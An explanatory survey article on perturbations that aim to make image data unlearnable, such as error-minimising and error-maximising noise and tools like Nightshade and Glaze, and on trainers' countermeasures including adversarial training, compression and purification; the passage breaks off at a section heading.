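# The track record of perturbations meant to stop models from learning

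## What does it take to stop a model from learning?

Machine-learning models learn from examples, many of them photographs, artworks and texts that other people made and put online. Since around 2020, researchers have built tools that let people alter such material slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on it learns little or learns the wrong thing. The alteration, called a *perturbation*, is meant to leave the material useful to people. The *protector* is whoever makes the change, such as a person posting selfies, an illustrator with an online portfolio or a company selling a language model's answers. The *trainer* is whoever collects the data and trains a model on it, with or without permission.

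People want such tools because the alternatives are weak. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point to a private company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without asking the people in them. Data owners can publish opt-out requests, but the developers of Nightshade, a tool for artists, say that trainers can ignore these "with zero consequences" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024).

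### How a model learns

A model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. To train an image classifier, the trainer collects pictures with labels such as "cat" or "truck", runs the pictures through the formula and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The trainer moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Afterwards, the trainer checks the model on a test set of pictures that were not used in training.

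Nothing in this procedure refers to cats. The loss falls whenever the output matches the label, whichever feature of the picture produced the match. As a toy example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. It had learned location, and nothing in the training data indicated that it should have learned shape. They call such a rule a *shortcut*. Shortcuts also occur outside toy examples. One pneumonia detector had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the X-ray, and to predict from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

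Which patterns a network relies on depends on how easily it can learn them as well as how well they predict the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied the two separately and concluded that a preference for easily learned patterns is a basic characteristic of deep networks.

A protector can exploit this by planting an easy pattern. Yu and colleagues generated random blocky patterns, clustered by class, without looking at any images or running a neural network. They added the patterns faintly to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18, a common network, reached 94.69% accuracy on ordinary test pictures after normal training and 13.54% after training on the altered photographs. Guessing would give 10%. A model's accuracy on unperturbed test data is called its *clean accuracy*, and it is the usual measure of whether a protection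 worked.

That experiment used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In practice, people often take a model already trained on a large general collection and continue training it on a smaller set of their own, which is called *fine-tuning*. They may update every parameter or freeze some layers and adjust the rest. Fine-tuning needs little data. DreamBooth, a method for personalising image generators, works from three to five pictures of a subject. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) treats a pretrained starting point as the typical case for unauthorised training. This is a problem for anyone trying to protect their pictures, because a pretrained model already has useful ways of representing a picture and depends less on what it would learn from the new data.

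### Small changes with large effects

The techniques for computing perturbations come from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. In one set of its examples, a network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though the photographs looked unchanged to a person. Finding such a change resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the search adjusts the pixels.

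*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough. The simplest model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the total. For n values and an average weight of size m, the total grows by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at about 0.03, the total grows by roughly 96m, whereas changing a single value from 0 to 1 moves it by about m. Random noise of the same size moves the total far less because its shifts mostly cancel out.

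Neural networks behave enough like this simple model for the same recipe to work on them:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation, x the picture, y its label, θ the parameters and J the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative.

The cap ε is the *perturbation budget*. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most eight levels. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used this budget in *Unlearnable Examples* because, they reasoned, people do not notice changes below it. Budgets are not always comparable across papers. Yu and colleagues, for instance, limited the perturbation's overall size rather than the change to each value. A fixed budget also does not guarantee that the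 changes are invisible. According to MediaNama, Nightshade's changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

An adversarial example in the original sense fools a model that has already been trained. The protections discussed here perturb the training pictures instead, so that a model trained on them fails on unaltered pictures.

### Working without the trainer's model

The recipe above requires a gradient from a model, but protectors almost never have access to the trainer's model. They use their own model, called a *surrogate*, and hope that the perturbation also works on the unknown one. A perturbation that works on both is said to *transfer*.

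Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on handwritten digits. They altered digits so that one network misclassified every one, then tested other networks on them. Digits altered using a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100, but the rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports a wider range in later results, from a few percent to almost 100% depending on the models and the data, and suggests computing the perturbation on several surrogates at once. Perturbations can also transfer between quite different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could each serve as a surrogate for every technique studied except decision trees.

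Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for why different models share flaws. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that models rely on patterns in the data that predict the label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. Two models trained on similar data will tend to find the same patterns, so a perturbation that tampers with those patterns will disturb both models. This explanation is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of parameters, and a protector has little reason to expect those to carry over to other models.

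### The protector's three demands

A protection has to leave the data useful to people. Huang and colleagues give the example of a selfie, which should still serve as a profile picture. The protection also has to make the trained model fail on unperturbed data, since a model that fails only on perturbed pictures would still recognise the person in security camera footage. This failure has to hold for models the protector has never seen.

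Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for images, write the demands as two conditions on the released picture x̃:

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

The first keeps the distance d between the original and the released version within the budget. In the second, F is the trainer's whole system, y is the result the trainer wants, and g is anything that happens to the picture after release, from compression to deliberate cleaning. The protector chooses x̃ once, and the trainer can choose F and g later.

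The first two demands conflict, because a fainter perturbation generally disturbs training less. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this trade-off among the field's main open difficulties. The third demand is harder to define. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18, then trained four types of network on the perturbed images. Accuracy on clean images was 19.93% for another ResNet-18, close to that for two of the other types, and 29.00% for the older VGG-11 design. Without the perturbation, all four exceeded 91%. The perturbations transferred well, but all four networks were image classifiers learning the same ten labels. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) points out that nobody knows what a trainer will use a public picture for; the task might be outlining or locating objects instead of naming them.

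### Four goals that are easy to confuse

Protection tools differ in what they are trying to achieve, and a result that counts as failure for one may be acceptable for another.

Unlearnable examples are training examples perturbed so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary data. The goal is to make the data useless, which can be achieved without harming the trainer's model if the trainer also has clean data. When Yu and colleagues perturbed half of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the untouched half alone reached 92.4% clean accuracy, and adding the perturbed half raised this only to 92.9%.

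Other tools try to *make a model learn something false*. A cloak is a perturbation that makes a model represent a face or an artistic style as a different one. A face-recognition system then attaches the wrong features to a name, or an image generator imitates the wrong painter. Fawkes and LowKey cloak faces, and Glaze cloaks styles. Data poisoning (placing data in a training set to damage or steer the model) can go further and corrupt a whole concept. Nightshade does this by breaking the link between a word in a prompt and what the image should show.

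Nightshade works by teaching models falsehoods, but its developers' stated goal, as quoted by MediaNama, was "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that buying a licence becomes a realistic alternative. *Making copying costly* is a more modest goal than prevention, and clean accuracy alone cannot measure it. Even when a trainer recovers a good model, the recovery may have taken extra computing, data or labour, and Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluations should count these. Antidistillation methods, which alter a language model's answers so that another model trained on them performs worse, also make most sense as a way to make copying costly, because a copier can usually collect more answers or look for them elsewhere.

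*Making copying detectable* aims to give the owner evidence for a dispute rather than to stop the trainer, so the copier's model may work perfectly. A watermark is a statistical pattern in data or outputs that lets their owner recognise them later, or recognise a model trained on them. One early version for images, Radioactive Data, used small changes to leave a measurable trace in any model that learned from the pictures. In the survey's notation, this approach replaces the requirement that F fail with a requirement that a test V succeed.

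### Who attacks whom, and three kinds of trainer

The original papers use "attacker" and "defender" in opposite senses. Research on poisoning began with saboteurs who tamper with someone else's training data, so the person who alters the data became the attacker. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) follow this convention in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* and call the person posting selfies the attacker, though they remark that this sounds odd when the trainer is the one invading someone's privacy. Yu and colleagues likewise call protections "availability attacks". Huang and colleagues instead call the data's owner the defender, and so does *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), where the attacker is the one who scrapes the data. Zhang and colleagues call the owner the "protector" but still call the trainer an "adversary". The terms "protector" and "trainer"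 are clearer because they describe what each party does.

Results also depend heavily on what kind of trainer the experimenters assumed. A *naive* trainer runs a standard recipe on scraped data without knowing or caring that some of it is perturbed. Even this trainer can defeat a weak protection by accident. Huang and colleagues found that random noise, with one fixed pattern for each class, ruined a network only late in training, so anyone who stopped after about 15 passes through the data avoided the damage.

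An *adaptive* trainer knows about the protection and chooses a training method or prepares the data to counter it. This can take little inside knowledge, because trainers can also use protection tools released to the public. They can run pictures through a tool, compare the original and protected versions, and train a model to treat them alike. They can also use *purification*, which means processing the protected data to remove the perturbation before training.

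The *waiting* trainer keeps the scraped pictures and tries again when better models appear, while the perturbations in them have not changed since upload. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this trainer "oblivious" because the strategy requires no knowledge of the protection. Few experiments cover this case, and many test little beyond the naive one. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers still validate most image protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

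## How do unlearnable examples work?

The protector wants any network that trains on the altered pictures to do badly on unaltered ones. Written out, this is one optimisation problem inside another:

choose δ to maximise L(clean pictures; θ(δ)), where θ(δ) minimises L(training pictures + δ; θ)

The protector wants the model to have a high loss L on clean pictures after the trainer has fitted its parameters θ to the perturbed ones. Solving this exactly would require calculating how each pixel change alters the outcome of an entire training run, which is not feasible for deep networks. Huang and colleagues solved an easier problem and chose perturbations that make the training loss as small as possible. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and made the loss as large as possible. Oddly, both methods work. Researchers usually call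 such perturbations *noise*, although most of them are carefully computed.

### A toy example

Suppose a protector has 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of trucks, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. The protector picks half of the positions at random. In every cat picture, the protector raises the values at those positions by 8/255 (about 0.03) and lowers all the others by the same amount. In every truck picture, the protector does the reverse.

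Suppose a classifier adds up the values at the chosen positions, subtracts the values at the other positions, and labels the picture "cat" if the result is above zero. The stamp contributes 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 to a cat's score and −96 to a truck's. The picture underneath contributes much less, because bright and dark pixels fall about equally on both sides of the subtraction. If its contribution lies between −40 and 40, every stamped cat scores at least 56 and every stamped truck at most −56, so the classifier labels all 2,000 correctly. Without the stamp, the sign of the score depends only on where the picture is bright, and the classifier is right about half the time.

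Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, stamped each of CIFAR-10's ten classes with its own random pattern and built a classifier whose weights were the ten patterns. Without any training, it sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 stamped pictures correctly. They also proved that such stamps make a dataset separable in this way if the pictures have enough pixels or the stamps are strong enough. However, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is negative for CIFAR-10, so it guarantees nothing there and the experiment is the better evidence.

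A deep network trained on the stamped pictures classified 100% of other stamped pictures correctly, but only 10.46% of clean ones. A trainer who set aside some of the scraped pictures to check the model would see only the 100% score.

### Error-minimising noise

Random stamps work only if all pictures in a class share the same one. Random noise that differs from picture to picture has little effect on training. Huang and colleagues wanted noise that could differ and still protect, so they computed it by solving

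min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here f is the surrogate and E is the average over all pictures x and labels y. Both minimisations push the same loss down, the outer one by adjusting the surrogate's parameters and the inner one by adjusting the noise. For CIFAR-10 with a separate pattern for each picture, the procedure alternates between them:

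1. Train the surrogate, which starts with random parameters, for ten steps on the perturbed pictures.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through all the pictures. For each one, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, move every pixel value by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any total change larger than ε. Do this 20 times.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed pictures. If it is still 1% or more, return to step 1.

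Step 2 is the recipe for adversarial examples with the sign reversed:

x′ ← clip(x′ − (ε/10) · sign(∇ₓ L))

The surrogate's training has to stay short between rounds, probably because a well-trained surrogate would recognise the pictures by itself and leave little loss for the noise to remove. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this alternation does not really solve a nested problem. The procedure never checks how a fully trained network would do on clean pictures, so the protector relies on an intuition about training.

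The intuition is that an example with a very small loss also produces a very small gradient. Classifiers usually train with the loss L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the network's score for that label is p − 1. An untrained network with ten classes gives p ≈ 0.1, so the loss is 2.30 and the slope is −0.9. Once p reaches 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the slope is −0.01. Backpropagation passes this slope through every layer, so the updates become roughly ninety times weaker. Huang and colleagues describe the result as leaving "nothing" to learn from the example.

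The trainer's network starts with its own random parameters, so its loss is not low until it has learned the noise. The noise is easy to learn, and once the network has learned it, the loss is close to zero and training does very little to move the parameters towards recognising cats. Consistent with this, *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* found that, from the same starting point, a network's parameters move less when it trains on protected data than when it trains on clean data.

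Huang and colleagues made the noise in two forms. *Per-image* noise gives every picture its own pattern, while *per-class* noise adds the same pattern to every picture with the same label, so ten patterns cover CIFAR-10. Generating per-class noise takes about 10% of the time needed to train a normal model, compared with 60% for per-image noise. Per-class noise also lowers accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 16.42% with per-class noise and to 19.93% with per-image noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, clean accuracy fell to 3.95% with per-class noise and 14.81% with per-image noise.

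But a shared pattern is easier to find. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues note in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) that averaging the pictures in a class can reveal it. Yu and colleagues observe that if the original version of one picture leaks, a trainer can work out the pattern and subtract it from all the other pictures.

### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues start from a model that has already trained on clean pictures, and keep its parameters θ* fixed. They then solve

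max over δ of Σ L(F(x + δ; θ*), y)

which is the ordinary way to make adversarial examples, applied to the training set. In a *targeted* version, they pick a wrong class g(y) for each class, such as "cat" for dogs, and push every picture towards it:

min over δ of Σ L(F(x + δ; θ*), g(y))

This method doesn't alternate between training a model and updating the perturbations, but the protector first needs a good model trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted version reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

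The network reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed training pictures but only 6.16% on their original versions. It had learned a lot, but with the wrong labels attached, so the explanation that there is nothing to learn doesn't apply here. Pushing a dog picture towards "cat" adds faint features that networks associate with cats, while the label remains "dog". A network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it later classifies clean cat pictures as dogs. With the targeted noise, the trained networks confused the pairs of classes that the protector had chosen.

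Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each perturbed picture the label that the protector's model assigned to it, so that a dog perturbed into a "cat" was now labeled "cat". Clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which is strong evidence that the noise carries real information about the wrong class. Relabeling doesn't help a trainer much, because the trainer would need the protector's model to find those labels.

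Targeting matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, untargeted noise reduced accuracy to 36.63%, while targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. The team suspects that untargeted noise pushes pictures into a few classes, which makes it less useful for telling labels apart, so the network doesn't use it.

Huang and colleagues had earlier tried error-maximising noise per image, but it did not stop models from learning. They computed each perturbation in 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the different outcomes to this. There is also disagreement about what counts as success. An accuracy of 6% is better than 10% if the aim is the lowest possible accuracy, but 10%, which is chance, is better if the aim is for the model to learn nothing from the data, because a network can only do worse than chance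 by having learned something about the classes.

### The shortcut explanation

Yu and colleagues looked for a shared property that could explain why noise made with opposite objectives has the same effect. They subtracted the original pictures from the protected ones to isolate the noise, and gave each piece of noise the label of its picture. Then they trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the pixel values. It reached 100% accuracy on error-minimising noise and on targeted error-maximising noise, so both are *linearly separable*, meaning that a linear classifier can sort them perfectly. It reached 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise, compared with 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

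The individual patterns in per-image noise cluster by class, and together they act much like the stamps in the toy example. The network learns the easy pattern as a shortcut, and using the picture as well would lower its loss very little. This corrects part of the original account by Huang and colleagues, who believed that per-image noise had no explicit connection to the labels and worked only by making the network ignore low-loss pictures.

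Yu and colleagues tested whether such a shortcut is enough by generating the random block patterns described earlier. These protected about as well as computed noise and took under three seconds to generate, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. The blocks were essential. Equally separable noise in which neighbouring pixels varied independently left accuracy high once the trainer used random cropping and flipping, which are standard steps in image training. A separable pattern therefore works only if it also survives the trainer's ordinary processing.

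### Evidence against the simple version

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues challenged both claims in the simple version of this account: that noise protects data because it is linearly separable, and that the network therefore learns only the noise. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracies differ somewhat from those in the original papers, which used other training settings.

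| Noise | Linear classifier on the noise alone | Clean accuracy after training | Best clean accuracy after refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per image | 100% | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-maximising | 100% | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Block patterns | 100% | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 13.77% | 58.73% |

Autoregressive noise is the counterexample to the first part. A fixed rule generates each of its values from neighbouring values, and a linear classifier sorts it less accurately than clean pictures (53.88% in the same test). It still protects data better than most linearly separable noise. A small two-layer convolutional network, which detects local patterns, can distinguish the noise's classes, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective noise has to be simple and that linear separability is only one form of simplicity.

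The last column concerns the second part. In a classifier network, many layers turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer turns the features into a label. The experimenters saved the network after each pass through the protected data, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer on 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained network with random features reached 35.97% this way. A score well above that means the network had learned something useful about real pictures, as it clearly had with error-maximising and autoregressive noise. Error-minimising noise was best at preventing this, and its per-class form gave 34.09%, slightly worse than random features.

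These numbers are better evidence of what the network contains than of what a trainer gains. They are the best results over all the saved versions, and they require 5,000 clean pictures. In the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a network trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 pictures, reached 82.30%. Someone worried about privacy may still care that the network contains the features at all.

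Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise another problem. If the noise were only a linear shortcut, linear classifiers should be the most vulnerable to it. Yet linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 still classify more than 30% of clean pictures correctly, while deep networks drop to around 10%. (The toy classifier fell to chance because its weights were the stamp itself. A classifier that learns its weights evidently picks up some of the picture too.) In their experiments on networks of different depths, deeper networks also lost more accuracy.

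Another proposed explanation is a fall in *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it was estimated between a network's features for clean pictures and its features for the protected versions. The value was 0.71 for a network trained on clean data, 0.67 with random noise, 0.64 with error-minimising noise and 0.59 with error-maximising noise. Noise designed to reduce mutual information brought it down to 0.50 and left the network at 9.95% accuracy. Across methods, the fall in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. This is useful for designing noise, but as an explanation it comes close to restating the result. If a network represents clean and protected pictures very differently, a classifier fitted to the protected ones will naturally fail on the clean ones. It is still unclear which patterns cause this difference,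 and why.

### Noise from a linear classifier alone

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published in January 2026, takes the shortcut account at its word and drops the deep surrogate. The protector first trains a linear classifier f on the clean pictures, then computes a perturbation for each picture by minimising

0.9 · CE(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

and releases x − δ. CE is the usual classification loss, so the first term makes δ alone enough for the classifier to identify the label. KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The second term makes the classifier give every class the same probability when it sees the released picture, so that the visible content is of little use to it. The shortcut left for the trainer's network is a link between the label and the negative of δ.

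Using a linear classifier as the surrogate, computing the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with 1,650 for error-minimising noise. The noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of five deep networks to between 1% and 4%. A linear classifier has no hidden layers and doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so the noise cannot depend on quirks that the surrogate shares with the trainer's network. These results are good evidence that a simple link between pattern and label is enough to make the noise effective, but they don't show that such a link is necessary. Autoregressive noise is effective without being linearly separable.

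A swapping test confirmed that the trained network had learned to link perturbations to labels. The researchers added the perturbation from one picture to an unrelated test picture and counted an answer as correct if it matched the perturbation's original label. The network scored 96.36%. A network trained with REM, a variant of error-minimising noise whose surrogate trains on adversarial examples, scored only 17.97%, although REM protects well against ordinary training. REM perturbations apparently do not work as labels when separated from their original pictures.

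The paper also argues that unlearnable examples in general make deep networks behave more like linear ones. It measures linearity by how much accuracy a network loses under the one-step adversarial change described earlier, which exploits linear behaviour. With a change of strength 1/255, networks trained with half of their data protected lost between 9.6 and 25.4 percentage points more than networks trained only on clean data, across all eight methods tested, including autoregressive noise.

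The pattern is consistent, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because networks can be vulnerable to adversarial changes for other reasons. More importantly, the network trained on half-protected data had supposedly become more linear but still had 89.73% accuracy on clean pictures, so linear behaviour alone cannot be what ruins a network.

### Why clean pictures still teach

That 89.73% fits the earlier result that protected pictures add little once a trainer also has clean ones. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* offers an explanation in terms of gradients. Let α be the protected share of the data, η the step size and L_c the loss on clean pictures. If the gradients from protected and clean pictures are at right angles, a training step changes the clean loss by approximately

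−η(1 − α) · ‖∇L_c‖²

This is what training on the clean pictures alone would do with a smaller step. The protected pictures neither help nor interfere.

The assumption holds only later in training. The researchers measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By the tenth pass through the data, it was near zero for every method. But for autoregressive noise it stayed at about 1 for the first three passes, so the network was learning almost the same things from the protected pictures as from clean ones. This fits the finding by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that networks learn useful features from autoregressive data in the first few passes and lose them later.

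The shortcut also depends on the task. A pattern that encodes "cat" lowers the loss only if the network has to output "cat". *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* reports that existing noise did little harm to networks trained on several tasks at once, and that these networks still learned to divide pictures into regions.

The noise is less effective on a pretrained network, because the network already has useful features and the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% when fine-tuned on clean pictures. With the noise, its parameters moved about as much as in normal training. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* attributes the weakness mainly to the noise itself, which does not resemble the natural images that the pretrained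 layers learned from.

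## Did unlearnable examples survive trainers who adapted?

Unlearnable examples mostly did not survive trainers who adapted, at least on the standard image datasets. Researchers have trained good classifiers on images protected with every widely studied kind of noise, in some cases by doing little more than compressing the images first. Protectors responded with noise that withstands particular countermeasures, but trainers could then switch to a different one. Trainers who get around the noise usually lose a few points of accuracy, use some extra computing, or both.

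### Adversarial training

The first countermeasure was *adversarial training*, which researchers had developed to make classifiers resist adversarial examples. It solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel value changing by more than ρ

For each batch of pictures, the trainer searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. The change can be no larger than ρ, the *radius*. Repeating the search at every training step makes the method slow. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, needed 5.3 hours on average to train a network this way on CIFAR-10, compared with under 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

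*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gave a theoretical reason why adversarial training should work against these perturbations. If the protector changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, the original picture lies within 8/255 of the protected one. A network that correctly labels every picture within that distance of the protected one therefore also correctly labels the original, which the trainer has never seen. More generally, the loss that adversarial training minimises on the protected data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data. The bound is only useful if the trainer can get that loss low, which becomes harder as the distance grows.

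In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures carrying error-minimising noise of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 13.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave 22.08% with a radius of 1/255, 71.43% with 2/255 and 88.62% with 4/255. On unprotected pictures, adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 gave 89.51%, so the noise lowered accuracy by less than one point. Adversarial training itself lowered accuracy by about five points, since ordinary training on unprotected pictures gave 94.66%. Targeted error-maximising noise failed at a radius of only 1/255, where adversarial training raised accuracy from 22.51% to 92.16%.

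These radii are smaller than the noise budget, so the argument by Tao and colleagues does not cover them. Apparently the trainer only has to disturb the noise enough to spoil the shortcut, and does not need a radius large enough to reach the original picture.

### Noise built for adversarial training

Fu and colleagues traced the failure of error-minimising noise to the training loss. The noise keeps the loss low only while the trainer uses the pictures as published. Once the trainer alters them to raise the loss, the network has something to learn again. *Robust error-minimising noise* (REM) therefore includes the trainer's move in the optimisation:

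min over θ of E[ min over δᵘ of max over δᵃ of L(f(x + δᵘ + δᵃ; θ), y) ]

The protector looks for noise δᵘ that keeps the loss low even after the trainer makes the change δᵃ that raises it most. The limit on the protector's noise must be larger than the limit on the trainer's change. Otherwise the trainer could choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which cancels the noise and restores the original picture.

REM noise with a budget of 8/255, designed for a radius of 4/255, limited adversarial training at that radius to 48.16% accuracy, compared with 88.62% for ordinary error-minimising noise. The protector also had to average over random crops and flips while computing the noise. Without that step, the trainer reached 89.41%. The protection did not transfer to every network, as a DenseNet-121 still reached 81.48%.

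The trainer moves second, however, and can pick a larger radius. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu and colleagues found that REM limited accuracy to 39.45% at a radius of 4/255 but allowed 81.91% at 6/255. With *Stable error-minimising noise* (SEM), a later design that trains the noise against random changes, accuracy rose from 29.77% to 86.82% between the same two radii. EntF, a method aimed at large radii, held accuracy to 75.72% at 8/255 but gave almost no protection against ordinary training, which reached 91.96%.

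*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, by Zhu and colleagues, proves that if the noise budget is four times the radius and the pictures have enough pixels, some noise keeps the pictures linearly separable whatever the trainer does within the radius. For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size and a radius of 2/255, the proof requires about 1.8 million values per picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, so the experiments are more informative here. Without cropping or flipping, adversarial training on error-minimising noise of 8/255 gave 10.13% accuracy at a radius of 2/255, 69.92% at 4/255 and 76.53% at 6/255. Accuracy fell to 61.70% at 16/255, because a network that has to ignore such large changes also loses real detail.

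Other protectors avoided small additive noise. CUDA filters every picture in a class with the same convolution, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and needs no iterative optimisation. One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel in each picture by a large amount, far outside any reasonable radius for adversarial training. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 21.08% accuracy with adversarial training, about the same as with ordinary training. But people can see the changed pixel, and other countermeasures raised accuracy to about 76%.

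### Editing the pictures first

A trainer can check with little computation whether a dataset contains protective noise and needs special treatment. A network with only two layers cannot fit ordinary photographs well, but it fits the noise easily. Zhu and colleagues found that such a network reached 57.33% accuracy on the unprotected CIFAR-10 training pictures and at least 97% on six protected versions. A related test, which adds a large constant to every pixel value, still detected the noise when only 60% of the pictures carried it.

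The standard remedies for overfitting (learning the training pictures too closely) did little to help. Dang and colleagues tested them on REM, where ordinary training reached 21.86% accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reached 25.08%, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, reached 11.24%. Converting a random share of the pictures to greyscale worked much better, at 45.62%, and adding random changes of colour and brightness raised accuracy to 55.62%. Greyscale merges each pixel's three colour values into one, so noise that raises red and lowers blue largely cancels out, while the object in the picture usually stays recognisable.

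*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) uses greyscale, JPEG compression and a reduced number of brightness levels. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. This helps the trainer because, according to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, natural pictures concentrate their energy in coarse patterns, while the noise is relatively strong in medium and fine ones.

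In the 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on images compressed with JPEG at quality 10 out of 100 reached 82.94% accuracy with error-minimising noise, 82.20% with REM and 83.12% without noise. The compression lowers accuracy, but the noise lowers it very little further. Compression at quality 30 reduced accuracy less, to 86.30% with error-minimising noise and 88.17% without noise. Coarser noise withstands compression better. In the 2023 experiments, noise made of 16 uniform regions limited accuracy to 67.11% under Image Shortcut Squeezing, probably because compression keeps large patches intact. Stronger augmentation and adversarial changes computed on a small network raised accuracy on the same noise to 93.51%.

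*Augmentation* means randomly editing the pictures during training, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. UEraser, another method from 2023, makes several edited versions of each picture early in training and trains on the one with the highest loss. Adversarial training works in a similar way but keeps changes to pixel values within a small radius, which a warp or a swap of colour channels can far exceed. Yu and colleagues had shown that a linearly separable pattern is enough to ruin training, and these edits make the pattern hard to match from one pass to the next. With UEraser, accuracy reached 91.41% on error-minimising noise but 69.63% on REM, which was designed to withstand some random edits.

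Error-maximising noise also resisted augmentation. UEraser reached 47.46% accuracy on it in the 2023 experiments, and the method combining augmentation with a small network reached 61.19%. Image Shortcut Squeezing did better, at 84.36%. A trainer can try several countermeasures on the same pictures and keep the best.

*Purification* with a generative model aims to rebuild the picture without the protective noise. AVATAR uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. It adds enough random noise to drown out the protector's pattern, then uses the model to remove both. The model has learned what natural pictures look like, so it restores plausible shapes and textures but is unlikely to restore the pattern. D-VAE instead passes each picture through a network that can encode only limited detail, which separates the noise from the rest. Both methods take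 more work than JPEG compression, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* points out that generative methods need complex models and substantial extra data.

### Holding back the early layers

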